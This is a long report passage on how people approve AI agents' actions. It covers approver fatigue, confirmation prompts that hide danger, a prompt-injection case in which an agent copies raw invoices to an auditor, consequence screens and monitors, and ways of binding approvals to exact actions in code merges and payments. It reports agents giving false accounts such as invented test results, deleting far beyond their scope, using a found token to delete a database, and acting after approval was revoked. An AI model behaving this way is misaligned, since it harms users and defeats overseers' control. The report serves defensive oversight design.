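If the reviewer starts by catching 17% of dangerous actions and tires in the same proportion, the number of catches shrinks by the same factor at every setting, because every catch in the simulation comes from the reviewer. The best share to send for review therefore stays the same, but the danger let through rises to about 90% at that share and 93% if everything is sent. Avoiding fatigue then gains less than three percentage points, down from 15.

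Fatigue therefore explains part of the failure, but not most of it. Limiting the number of requests is still worthwhile, especially since an attacker can exploit an overloaded approver.

Anthropic's experiment can't show which of the other causes led testers to approve a dangerous command early in a session. Researchers could learn more by asking similar testers, who have no other work to do, which of the same commands are dangerous. Testers who still misjudged the commands would need a clearer description of the action, even if they had only a few requests to answer.

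## What does the approver need to be shown?

An approver can recognise a dangerous action only if the request shows what makes it dangerous, and many requests don't. Some are too vague to judge, some repeat the agent's mistaken account of the action, and some leave out how much the action will affect. Others describe one harmless-looking step and omit the earlier steps that make it harmful.

### Requests that hide the danger

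A confirmation prompt can show the exact command without making clear what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, describes a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script. Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In another example, when a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user only needed to see the file's name and the word before and after the change.

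*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends showing the approver a summary in plain language, for example that the agent wants to email the attached report to a named person. It also recommends a coloured marker for reversibility and a panel with the agent's reasons. Most people would find the summary easier to read than a shell command. But if the agent writes the summary, it will include the agent's mistakes. An agent that takes a shared branch for a local one will ask to delete "old local branches", and the approver will see nothing wrong.

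Agents often don't notice the damage they cause. In 68% of the file-handling reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't measure how often agents' descriptions are inaccurate in ordinary work.

Agents usually describe their code changes accurately. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared the descriptions with the changes and found a consistently close match in meaning. However, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) notes that reviewers depend on these descriptions to learn a change's purpose and scope, and that agents write them without human oversight. A reviewer who has read 50 accurate descriptions has little reason to check the next one against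 the code.

A request can also describe the right kind of action but omit its scope. In 50 of the file-handling reports, the agent understood the task but went too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is the usual abbreviation for a user's home folder, and deleted that folder instead. A summary with the intended file name would have looked harmless, but software that worked out what the command referred to could have shown the real target.

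The table gives invented examples of a bad and a good request for the same action.

| Action | Bad request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Clean up old branches | Delete 14 branches from the server your team shares. Three contain work saved nowhere else. You asked: "clean up old branches". |
| Payment | Pay the supplier's invoice | Transfer $18,400 to an account you have never paid before. This supplier's last invoice was for $1,840. You may not be able to get the money back. |
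| Email | Send customers the new prices | Send a message to 2,316 customers with a spreadsheet that includes your supplier costs. You asked: "send customers the new prices". You can't recall it. |

Software could supply most of these details without relying on the agent. The server has a list of its branches, the bank has a payment history, and the email program can count the recipients. Detecting that a spreadsheet contains supplier costs is harder, because that requires a record of where its contents came from.

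### Showing changes before they become permanent

With files, the system can let the agent run a command and then show the user what the command changed. YoloFS, a system from the file-handling study, does this. It keeps the agent's changes in a separate area, where the agent can work with them as if they were permanent. When the agent has finished, the user sees which files it added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the changes. The agent can't make that decision itself.

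YoloFS also shows the agent what each command did, so it can reverse its own mistakes. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agents left them for the user to accept or reject. The tests didn't measure how many users would have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as with the ordinary setup, and needed fewer interactions with the user.

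This approach can't hold back an email or a payment, because those effects occur outside the file system. It also can't undo an agent reading a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens files that may contain secrets. For all these actions, the approver must judge a prediction of what will happen.

### Local and cumulative violations

Hossain and colleagues studied requests that look harmless because the evidence against them is in earlier steps. In their main example, an agent has the job of reconciling invoices from suppliers. The user also wants it to send the results to an outside auditor, but "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains a prompt injection that leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor.

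The user has permitted the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A plain summary of the kind the handbook recommends would be accurate, but it would give a careful approver no reason to refuse. The action breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

The researchers call this a cumulative violation, which an approver can recognise only by connecting the proposed action with earlier events. A local violation is visible in the request itself, as when an agent proposes to send a file to a prohibited recipient. Displaying the recipient prominently helps the approver catch local violations, but in the invoice case it would only confirm that the file was going to the right person.

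A full log of the agent's work would contain the missing evidence. But the approver would have to find the relevant entries among many others and work out how they fit together. The researchers designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that does this work for the approver. It follows four principles:

1. Repeat the user's original restriction word for word, so the approver doesn't have to rely on memory.
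2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the system's own record instead of the agent's paraphrase, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
3. Describe the combined effect of the proposed action and the earlier steps in one statement.
4. Link every claim to the recorded events that support it, and show any gaps in the evidence as gaps.

In the invoice case, the screen begins with the user's restriction, "summary totals only." The file's history and the details of the proposed transfer appear below it. The last item, just above the buttons, is a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the approver has to compare the statement with the restriction and decide.

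### Tracking where a file came from

To write that statement, the system needs a history of the file that doesn't depend on the agent's account. A recorder logs each tool call as it happens, including its inputs and effects. When the agent reads inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and writes a new file *z*′, the system updates the file's recorded origins, *L*(*z*′), by the rule

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

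A new file inherits the origins of everything that went into it, so the raw invoice rows appear among the origins of `report.csv`, whatever the agent calls the file. The rule is deliberately cautious, since it includes an input even if the agent copied nothing from it.

To judge the invoice case, the record has to show both where a file came from and whether the agent copied it or derived it in some other way, because a file of summary totals comes from the raw rows just as a copy would. A program called the monitor then compares the action's likely effect with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It uses "unknown" when the history is incomplete.

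### What the approvers did

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface, and made 12 decisions about email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The volunteers made 960 decisions in total, and each interface had 120 on unsafe requests and 120 on legitimate ones.

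| Interface | Information shown | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The exact action, the user's restriction and all earlier events in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
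| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when the log replaced the conventional prompt, and by another 8.3 points when the researchers reorganised the same facts.

That last difference may be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the new layout prevents more unsafe approvals than a log. After adjusting for task type, task length and request order, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence for showing the extra facts is much stronger, because an interval of similar width around the 22.5-point drop would not include zero.

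People shown the longer displays also refused more legitimate requests, so part of the drop in unsafe approvals came from greater suspicion of all requests. But the fourth group was also better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Its members refused 14% of legitimate requests. Under the usual statistical model of such decisions, people who had only become more suspicious would have had to refuse about 29% of them to refuse as many unsafe requests as the fourth group did. The fourth group also understood the requests better, answering 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for the conventional prompt.

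The fourth group still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. It and the group that used the log each approved seven of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. The fourth group also approved seven of 40 local violations, even though the recipient or other forbidden detail was on the screen, so missing information isn't the only reason people approve unsafe requests.

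The extra information also took effort to use. The median decision took twice as long as with a conventional prompt, and ratings on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 43.0 out of 100.

In ordinary use, far fewer than half of the requests would be unsafe. If five in 1,000 were, and people made errors at the same rates as in the study, the consequence screen would stop between one and two more unsafe actions per 1,000 requests than a conventional prompt would. Approvers would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend roughly four and a half hours longer reading. This might be worthwhile for payments or the deletion of live databases, but hardly for edits to files under version control. The benefit could be smaller, since people tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare.

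### Can software supply the evidence reliably?

The volunteers always saw correct statements about what an action would do. In real use, the monitor has to identify those consequences itself, so the researchers tested it separately, without human participants.

In a test on 120 proposed actions that broke a user's restriction and 120 matching harmless ones, the system detected 107 of the violations, missed seven and classified six as unknown. It detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It raised a false alert on five of the harmless actions and classified two as unknown. The missed violations matter more than the overall rate suggests, because an approver who sees an incomplete history may assume that the system has checked everything.

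Removing parts of the monitor showed which information it needed. Without the links between files and their origins, it detected 48 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. Without a record of earlier events, it detected 16. When it could not compare actions with the user's restriction, it detected 30, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120. This supports the first design principle, since one user may accept a transfer that another forbids.

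The researchers also used the monitor to block actions automatically. They ran agents based on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on tasks that contained malicious instructions. With blocking on, the number of runs in which an unauthorised action took effect, out of 120 per agent, fell from 52 to six for the Llama agent and from 58 to seven for the Qwen agent. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

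These results depend on a complete record of what the agent did. When the researchers removed part of that record, the monitor detected only 51 of 80 cumulative violations. Blocking every unknown case then cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. Real agents often use services that record little about where data came from, so this test may be closer to everyday conditions. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person and explaining what evidence is missing, instead of blocking them.

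False alerts would also be a bigger problem in practice. If five actions in 1,000 were violations and the monitor performed as it did with the full record, blocking all alerts and unknown cases would stop about 12 harmless actions for every violation.

### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found this in studies of people checking a web-browsing agent's answers. In the first study, described earlier, several participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent estimated the child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the participants noticed. The estimate was in the agent's long log, but nothing made it stand out.

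The researchers then gave 12 people three kinds of summary to help them check answers. Participants recognised nine of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so the checklist tasks may have been easier. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is a reason to be cautious about panels that show why an agent wants to act, because a sensible plan can make the approver less likely to check whether the agent carried it out properly.

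In the final study, 12 new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with an improved one. The new display listed requirements and assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. With it, participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 with the original. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the original.

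But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the old one. With so few people, both the gain in speed and the rise in confidence are uncertain. The interval for speed includes no effect, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. Participants were checking finished answers, not approving actions. Still, an approver who feels sure has less reason to open the evidence or ask a colleague, so even a modest rise in misplaced confidence could do harm at a confirmation gate.

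The marks on the checklist may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared them from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly counted as met got a green tick. Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen took its facts from recorded events and gave no verdict. Confidence matched accuracy slightly better among people who used this screen than among those who used the log. The studies are too small and too different to show that the ticks caused the false confidence, but the comparison is a reason to show approvers recorded facts rather than the agent's assessment of its own work.

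A summary can be wrong or incomplete even when it is based on recorded facts. Hossain and colleagues warn that people might rely too heavily on their screen, and recommend testing whether approvers notice deliberately incorrect statements.

### The Citibank payment

In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a payment of about $900 million that the bank never intended to make. No AI agent was involved, but the payment passed through several confirmation steps, and none of the three realised what it would do. This account follows the federal appeals court ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2d Cir. 2022), which restates the trial judge's findings.

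Citibank handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On August 11 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The remaining principal, about $894 million, was not due for three years. But the easiest way to enter the transaction in Citibank's software was to record the whole loan as repaid and direct the principal to an internal account, so that it would stay at the bank.

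The software sent payments outside the bank by default. To keep the principal in the bank, staff had to tick three boxes, labelled "FRONT", "FUND" and "PRINCIPAL", and enter the internal account number for each. The bank's manual explained this, but all three people believed that "PRINCIPAL" alone was enough.

Citibank required one person to enter a payment, a second to check it and a third to approve it. The first person ticked one box and emailed the second that the principal was going to the internal account. The second reviewed the entry, agreed and passed it to a senior manager, who replied, "Looks good, please proceed." The emails described what the staff intended, much as an agent's summary describes what the agent believes it is doing. Adding approvers gives little protection against a mistaken belief they all share.

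The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue. The warning didn't show the amount or whether it was interest, principal or both. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES". His answer was reasonable for the payment he had in mind, but that payment was less than 1% of what the software sent.

A warning that $894 million in principal and $7.8 million in interest were about to leave the bank would have contradicted what all three believed. Showing the amounts without the destination might not have been enough. That evening, the employee who had entered the payment sent colleagues screenshots that listed both sums as paid, and he saw nothing wrong because he still thought the principal had gone to the internal account.

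The checker found the error the next morning while comparing the previous day's payments with the bank's records. Citibank asked for the money back, and lenders returned about $385 million. Ten investment managers, acting for 126 other lenders, refused to return about $500 million. Revlon was in severe financial trouble, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so full repayment was worth far more to these lenders than the debt.

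In 2021 the trial court ruled that the managers could keep the money, because the lenders had received exactly what Revlon owed them and had not known of the mistake. The Second Circuit set that judgment aside in September 2022, holding that the managers had been on notice of the mistake and that the lenders had not been entitled to repayment at the time. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reported in December 2022 that Citibank had settled with all ten managers, 28 months after the payment.

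## How is an approval tied to the action that is then carried out?

An approver judges an action as it stands when they see the request. The software carries it out seconds or days later, and by then it may no longer be the action they approved.

The content of an action may change after a person approves it. For example, a tenant approves a rent payment, and malicious code in the web page replaces the landlord's account number before the browser sends the form. The situation may also change. A manager approves a software release on Friday and withdraws the approval on Saturday after hearing of a fault, but the agent releases the software on Monday anyway. An agent may also use one approval twice. For example, a shop owner approves a $40 refund, the connection drops, and the agent tries again, so the customer receives $80. Finally, an agent may bypass the gate. An agent waiting for a reviewer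 can publish without the review if it has the publishing password.

To prevent these failures, software has to compare the action with the approval immediately before the action runs. A clearer request can't prevent them, because they can happen even when the approver fully understood the request.

### From review to merge

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that requires this comparison. Its main example is a merge, which adds a proposed change to a project's shared code.

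The design relies on fingerprints, or hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program calculates from a file or message. The same content always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a different one. With a modern method, nobody can in practice construct different content that has the same fingerprint.

Suppose a coding agent proposes a change to a program's source code, tests and deployment settings. The system first notes which version of the organisation's approval rules applies and which earlier decisions are on file, and checks that every planned route to the merge includes a suitable gate. It then collects the evidence the rules require, such as the changed lines and the test results. A reviewer examines this evidence and approves, edits or rejects the change. The system adds the decision to a ledger whose existing entries cannot be changed.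 The new entry records the reviewer, the evidence, the version of the rules, the time and the fingerprint of the approved change.

The agent can't merge the change itself. A separate program, the commit adapter, does so only if four conditions hold:

1. The run passed a suitable gate. If a change to deployment settings needs a security reviewer, another team member's approval doesn't cover it. The system works out the route from its own log of the steps, never from the model's account.
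2. The rules and records are those fixed at the start. The adapter rejects a decision that someone made under a different version of the rules or with different earlier decisions on file.
3. The content is what the reviewer approved. If the agent adds a line after the review, the fingerprint no longer matches. If the reviewer edited the change, the ledger holds fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter merges only the result.
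4. Any reuse of an earlier decision is valid. The new case must match the old one under the same version of the rules, and the earlier reviewer must have the authority that the gate requires. The system writes a new ledger entry that points back to the original decision. If a rule approved the change automatically, the change must have passed the checks that the rule specifies.

If a condition fails, the adapter blocks the merge, and the system rechecks the plan or seeks a new decision. The adapter can use a decision only once per run. If the merge service doesn't respond, the adapter retries with a key derived from the ledger entry, so the service can recognise a duplicate. A service that ignores such keys could still carry out the action twice.

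*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the third condition to agents that use web pages. The software records the recipient and amount when the user approves a payment, then compares them with the request the browser is about to send. If either differs, it cancels the payment and asks the user again. In the paper's tests, changing the details after approval completely defeated an ordinary confirmation prompt. The check works no matter how or when the page changed, but it covers only the recorded details.

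### Approvals that lapse before the action

Fixing the rules at the start of a run makes a decision easy to reconstruct later, but the four conditions don't require those rules to be current when the merge happens. If the organisation tightens them an hour later, the merge can still go ahead under the old ones. A matching fingerprint also doesn't prove the change is still safe, because a colleague may have merged something incompatible in the meantime.

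*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives an example in which an agent prepares a software release and someone then revokes the only approval. A check confirms that the software version hasn't changed, and the service releases it. All five models tested mostly completed such tasks without authority unless something alerted them, even when they could have discovered the change in authority with tools they already had.

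The paper's remedy is to require valid authority for the exact action at the moment it takes effect. Often one service holds the approval and another makes the change, in which case the approval service issues a reservation that covers only that change, expires and works once. The other service uses up the reservation in the same step as it makes the change, so an agent can't save it for later. This doesn't depend on the agent noticing that anything has changed.

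### Why the agent must not hold the credential

The adapter's checks are useless if the agent can merge without going through the adapter. Before agents were used, the person who approved a merge typically also held the credential for it, which is a password, token or key that a service accepts as proof of authority. With an agent, a reviewer may read the change in one program while the agent holds the credential in another, so the agent can merge without waiting for the reviewer's decision. The PocketOS agent deleted a database using a token it had found in an unrelated file.

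Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore give the credential only to the adapter. Someone who takes over the agent can prevent a merge but can't forge an approval or merge without one. The guarantee fails if an attacker controls the adapter, the ledger or another trusted part of the system.

A developer can keep the credential away from the agent in several ways. The system can issue the adapter a short-lived token that works only for one step and one fingerprint. A network restriction can force every request to the merge service through a program that checks for an approval. The operating system can also hide the credential from the agent's tools. The researchers leave this to developers and note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the agent can reach the user's own credentials.

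*ZeroGate* (2026) also distinguishes permission to use a tool from permission for every request sent to it. Each approval is a signed pass that covers one exact action, expires quickly and works once. A trusted program reconstructs the final request, including its contents, and a gate checks it against the pass. Before the request goes out, the gate records that the pass has been used. If the system crashes between these two steps, the user may have to approve the action again, but for a payment that is much better than sending it twice.

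Some services exclude agents entirely. Royal Bank of Canada decided to block personal AI agents made by other companies from direct access to its online banking, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). This protects customers from agents that log in with the customer's full authority, but it also blocks agents that would ask for approval before every payment.

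### Tests of the guarded-commit design

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their plan checker on 999 artificial plans with 333 different layouts. Some plans had no gate, the wrong kind of gate, or a gate on only some of the routes. The checker accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. Because the researchers wrote the plans themselves, the test shows that the checker works as intended on known faults, but not how well the whole system would resist an agent that tried to get around it.

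They also replayed 271,035 recorded cases in which people had reviewed code changes, machine translations or writing suggestions. The system reproduced the recorded fingerprint in all 252,386 cases that included the final content. Reproducing the fingerprint is a basic requirement for any such record, and is little evidence that the design prevents mistakes.

The replay is more informative about reusing approvals. The researchers worked out what would have happened if the system had reused an earlier decision whenever a new case exactly matched the earlier one. Code changes had to have the same project, changed lines and test results. Translations had to have the same source text and languages, and writing suggestions the same preceding text and prompt type. The last column of the table divides the paper's overall disagreement rate by the share of reviews skipped.

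| Type of work | Recorded cases | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | About 4% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | About 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | About 38% |

Reuse would have saved almost no work on code, because exact matches were so rare. It would have saved more in the other two types of work, but about a third of the reused decisions contradicted what the person had done. Some of these contradictions may not be errors, since two translators can reasonably treat the same draft differently. But the match ignored the surrounding text, and the same sentence may need a different translation in another article, so requests that look identical to software can still need different decisions.

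The recorded data contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the replay couldn't test that part of the fourth condition. The researchers also made no comparison with an approval system in actual use. GitHub, a code-hosting service, can already tie an approval to the changed lines, though not to a fixed copy of the evidence or a version of the rules. Nobody has measured how many mistakes the additional checks would prevent. Even with them, the adapter will merge a faulty change if the reviewer approved it.

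### Payments

An EU directive requires banks to tie a customer's approval of a remote electronic payment to a specific amount and payee, according to the European Banking Authority (EBA). This safeguard, called dynamic linking, is in addition to strong customer authentication, in which the bank verifies the customer with at least two separate proofs, such as a phone and a fingerprint scan.

The detailed rule is in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* of a 2018 EU regulation. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and generate an authentication code specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, so if a customer approves €80 to a bookshop, the code can't be used to send €81 or to pay a different shop. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering. The regulation doesn't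 prescribe a technology, but its preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible solutions.

When a customer agrees to let a hotel block an exact sum on a card, the code is specific to that sum. For a batch of payments, the code is specific to the total and the payees, but the text doesn't require it to depend on how the total is divided. If someone approves €900 for one supplier and €100 for another, swapping the two amounts would leave the total and the payees unchanged.

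Dynamic linking also doesn't cover what the customer is buying. An agent that orders the wrong printer from the right shop at the expected price passes the check. If the agent enters the wrong payee before the customer sees the request, and the customer approves it without noticing, the customer receives a valid code for the wrong payment.

The EU is preparing a new payment regulation, and the compromise text of April 2026 keeps dynamic linking for remote payments (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reported a few days after the vote that the Council had adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. Parliament had yet to hold its second reading. The regulation will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, an Italian news report by Il Sole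 24 Ore Radiocor.

Under the new text, payments that a merchant initiates without the customer's involvement don't need strong authentication. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that an agent's purchase doesn't qualify as such a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), because a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. An MIT also requires the customer to give standing permission to the merchant, but people usually give it to their agent. This is one practitioner's reading of a text that wasn't yet law, and the regulation leaves room for other exemptions based on risk, amount or recurrence. If the reading is right, a company can't avoid authentication merely by having an agent make the purchase.

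### Purchases by agents

AP2 is a protocol for purchases by AI agents. According to its documentation, payment systems were built on the assumption that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, which doesn't hold when an agent makes the purchase. Under the protocol's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, signed documents called mandates record what a user has authorised.

Before a purchase, the merchant signs a description of the order. A Checkout Mandate then shows the merchant that the agent may buy it, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Both mandates contain the fingerprint of the signed order, so the approval covers the goods as well as the amount and the payee. The merchant must refuse the purchase if the order has changed.

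The protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the user approves on what the specification calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code with no language model. If the user is present, they see the final order and approve it directly.

A user who will be absent approves conditions instead. *Agent Payments Protocol*, a guide by the payment company Worldline, gives the example of a user who wants a new model of sneaker from a particular shop as soon as it goes on sale, if the price is under €250. The guide uses the names from an earlier version of the protocol. In version 0.2, the user signs open mandates that contain such conditions and identify the agent's signing key. When the sneakers go on sale, the agent prepares the order and signs the final mandates. The merchant checks the order against the user's conditions, and the company that provides the payment details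 checks the payment.

This protects the user only against purchases that break the stated conditions. If the user didn't specify a size, a pair in the wrong size for €249 would pass every check. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with dynamic linking, because the user agrees to a maximum before anyone knows the exact amount. The signed conditions may be good evidence of what the user wanted but still not meet the bank's duty to authenticate the payment.

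To limit reuse, AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, which should stop it from using one approval for several orders. But this rule depends on the shopping agent to follow it, and the protocol treats that agent as untrusted. To enforce the limit on a faulty agent, the merchant or a payment company also has to track which mandates the agent has used.

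After a purchase, the agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment, and the company that provides the payment details also receives the payment receipt. In a dispute, an investigator can recalculate the fingerprints to confirm that the order, the mandates and the receipts belong together. These records could show what the user approved, but the specification does not define how long companies must keep them or how a dispute proceeds.

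These systems are at an early stage. *Agentic Payments* (2026), a report by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, found in September that payments by agents had a small market share and that most products were still in testing or early trials. By May, AP2 had passed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, according to the unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026). EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for merchants, card issuers and networks to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

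### Standing approvals

An open mandate and the "always allow" option on a permission prompt are both standing approvals, because they permit actions that the user hasn't yet seen. The Bundesbank expects limits on agents' payments, such as maximum amounts, to work like a direct debit mandate, in which a customer lets a company collect money from their account.

A standing approval often covers much more than the original request. A user who wants to run one Python script may save a rule that allows every Python script, as many Claude Code users have done. The approval can also widen later without a change in wording. If a user always allows `python3 setup.py` and the agent then rewrites `setup.py`, the same command runs new code. A rule that included the script's fingerprint would stop matching, and the harness would ask again. Permission to empty a test database also becomes far more dangerous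 if somebody later uses that database for real customers.

A standing rule that is too broad can approve work that a person would have changed. *Guarded Commits* used translation data to simulate a rule that skipped human review for short passages from low-risk sources if they passed automatic checks of terminology and structure. Together with exact reuse, the rule raised the share of skipped reviews from 16.8% to 25.0%. But in about 63% of the additional cases, the person had made a different decision, usually by editing the draft. Some of these edits smoothed clumsy wording or moved phrases, which the automatic checks didn't look for. Because the ledger showed which rule had approved each case, the researchers could trace the extra disagreements to this rule.

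Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that every such rule state which cases it covers, what its checks can miss and how to reverse a mistake. For example, a rule might let an agent merge documentation changes without review, but only for listed files that pass the other checks. They warn against creating a rule merely because reviewers have usually agreed with the system. An approver who has stopped reading requests will also agree with nearly all of them, so a high approval rate is not enough reason to remove the gate.

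A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. If a user allows payments of up to €50 to a supplier for 30 days, and the agent makes ten a day, it can spend €15,000. A total limit of €500 would cap the loss without requiring more prompts. The proposed EU regulation has a similar rule for recurring bank transfers that a payee requests. The payer must authenticate when setting up the agreement, which must state how often payments occur and their amounts, or the circumstances in which the amounts can vary.

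A standing approval can expire after a fixed time, after a number of uses or when something relevant changes. The same regulation requires services that display a customer's account information to authenticate the customer again if at least 180 days have passed. That interval may be reasonable for viewing a balance, but it would be very long for permission to make payments. In the guarded-commit design, an earlier approval can't be reused if the rules change, the content differs or the reviewer no longer has the necessary authority. These limits are often more useful than an expiry date, because a permission can become unsafe the day after a user grants it.

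Short-lived approvals produce more prompts, and approvers may then read each one less carefully. For edits to files under version control, one approval for the whole task is usually a sensible compromise. For irreversible actions, an approval should normally cover one exact action, with an exception for routine actions that have a fixed recipient and a total limit. An approval's time limit should start when the system collects the evidence, not when the approver clicks "yes". Software such as LangGraph can hold a request for days, so someone who answers on Friday may be approving a payment based on Monday's account balance.

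## Which changes make approvers more careful?

Few researchers have tested ways of making people more careful when they approve an AI agent's actions. Most of the evidence comes from studies of how people respond to software warnings or take advice from an AI system, and neither task is quite the same as approving an agent's actions.

### Asking less often

A request that appears twice a week stands out more than one that appears every two minutes, so developers can let harmless actions run without approval and request confirmation only for the rest. An undo period or recoverable deletion can remove the need for a gate, because the user can reverse a mistake after seeing it.

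Turan argues that a guard that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. That conclusion comes from the model of a tiring reviewer, and the evidence from real people is mixed. Students in Vance and colleagues' field experiment saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, but still rejected fewer risky apps as the weeks passed. In Yan's study, an AI filter cut the requests from 18 to 10 without raising the share of overstepping actions that people blocked.

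Yan also let 35 participants reduce the number of requests by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They answered an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but the share of overstepping actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower (95% interval 8 to 32) than among people who were asked about every action. They also saved little or no time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting rules.

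Overly permissive rules explain little of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overstepping actions that ran. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overstepping actions without requiring anyone's attention. This is limited evidence that refusing outright works better than prompting again, because ten of the 16 covered private information, which none of the day's necessary actions involved. A "never" rule on spending would also have blocked the purchases that the user wanted.

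### Approving a plan

With plan approval, the agent describes how it will do a task, and the user accepts or changes the plan before work starts. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* drafted plans with their agents because agents on their own often filled gaps in the instructions incorrectly. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests they engage with them.

A plan helps the user catch a wrong goal, but it leaves out details that the agent settles later. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a particular command. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use current agents and found that the most frequent error was a mismatch between the step an agent listed and the step it took. In one case, the agent listed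 a click on 4 July as the start date of a trip but selected 9 July, so reviewing the plan would not have revealed the mistake.

Agents also change course when they meet a problem. The PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume to get around an obstacle, so a plan written at the start would probably not have mentioned the deletion. Approving a plan therefore shouldn't count as approving every irreversible action that follows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes two separate safeguards, a preview of the plan before work begins and a confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

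In a design from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent looks for important choices that its plan leaves open and asks about them before starting any work that depends on the answers. For example, "Clean up old branches" doesn't specify whose branches. The agent won't ask, however, if it wrongly assumes it knows the answer.

### Choosing when to ask during a long task

One early mistake can spoil all the later work if an agent asks for confirmation only at the end, but if it asks after every step, the user may as well do the job by hand. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimise the user's expected time. Every check takes time. If something is wrong, the user also has to find the first bad step and correct it, and the agent has to redo everything from there.

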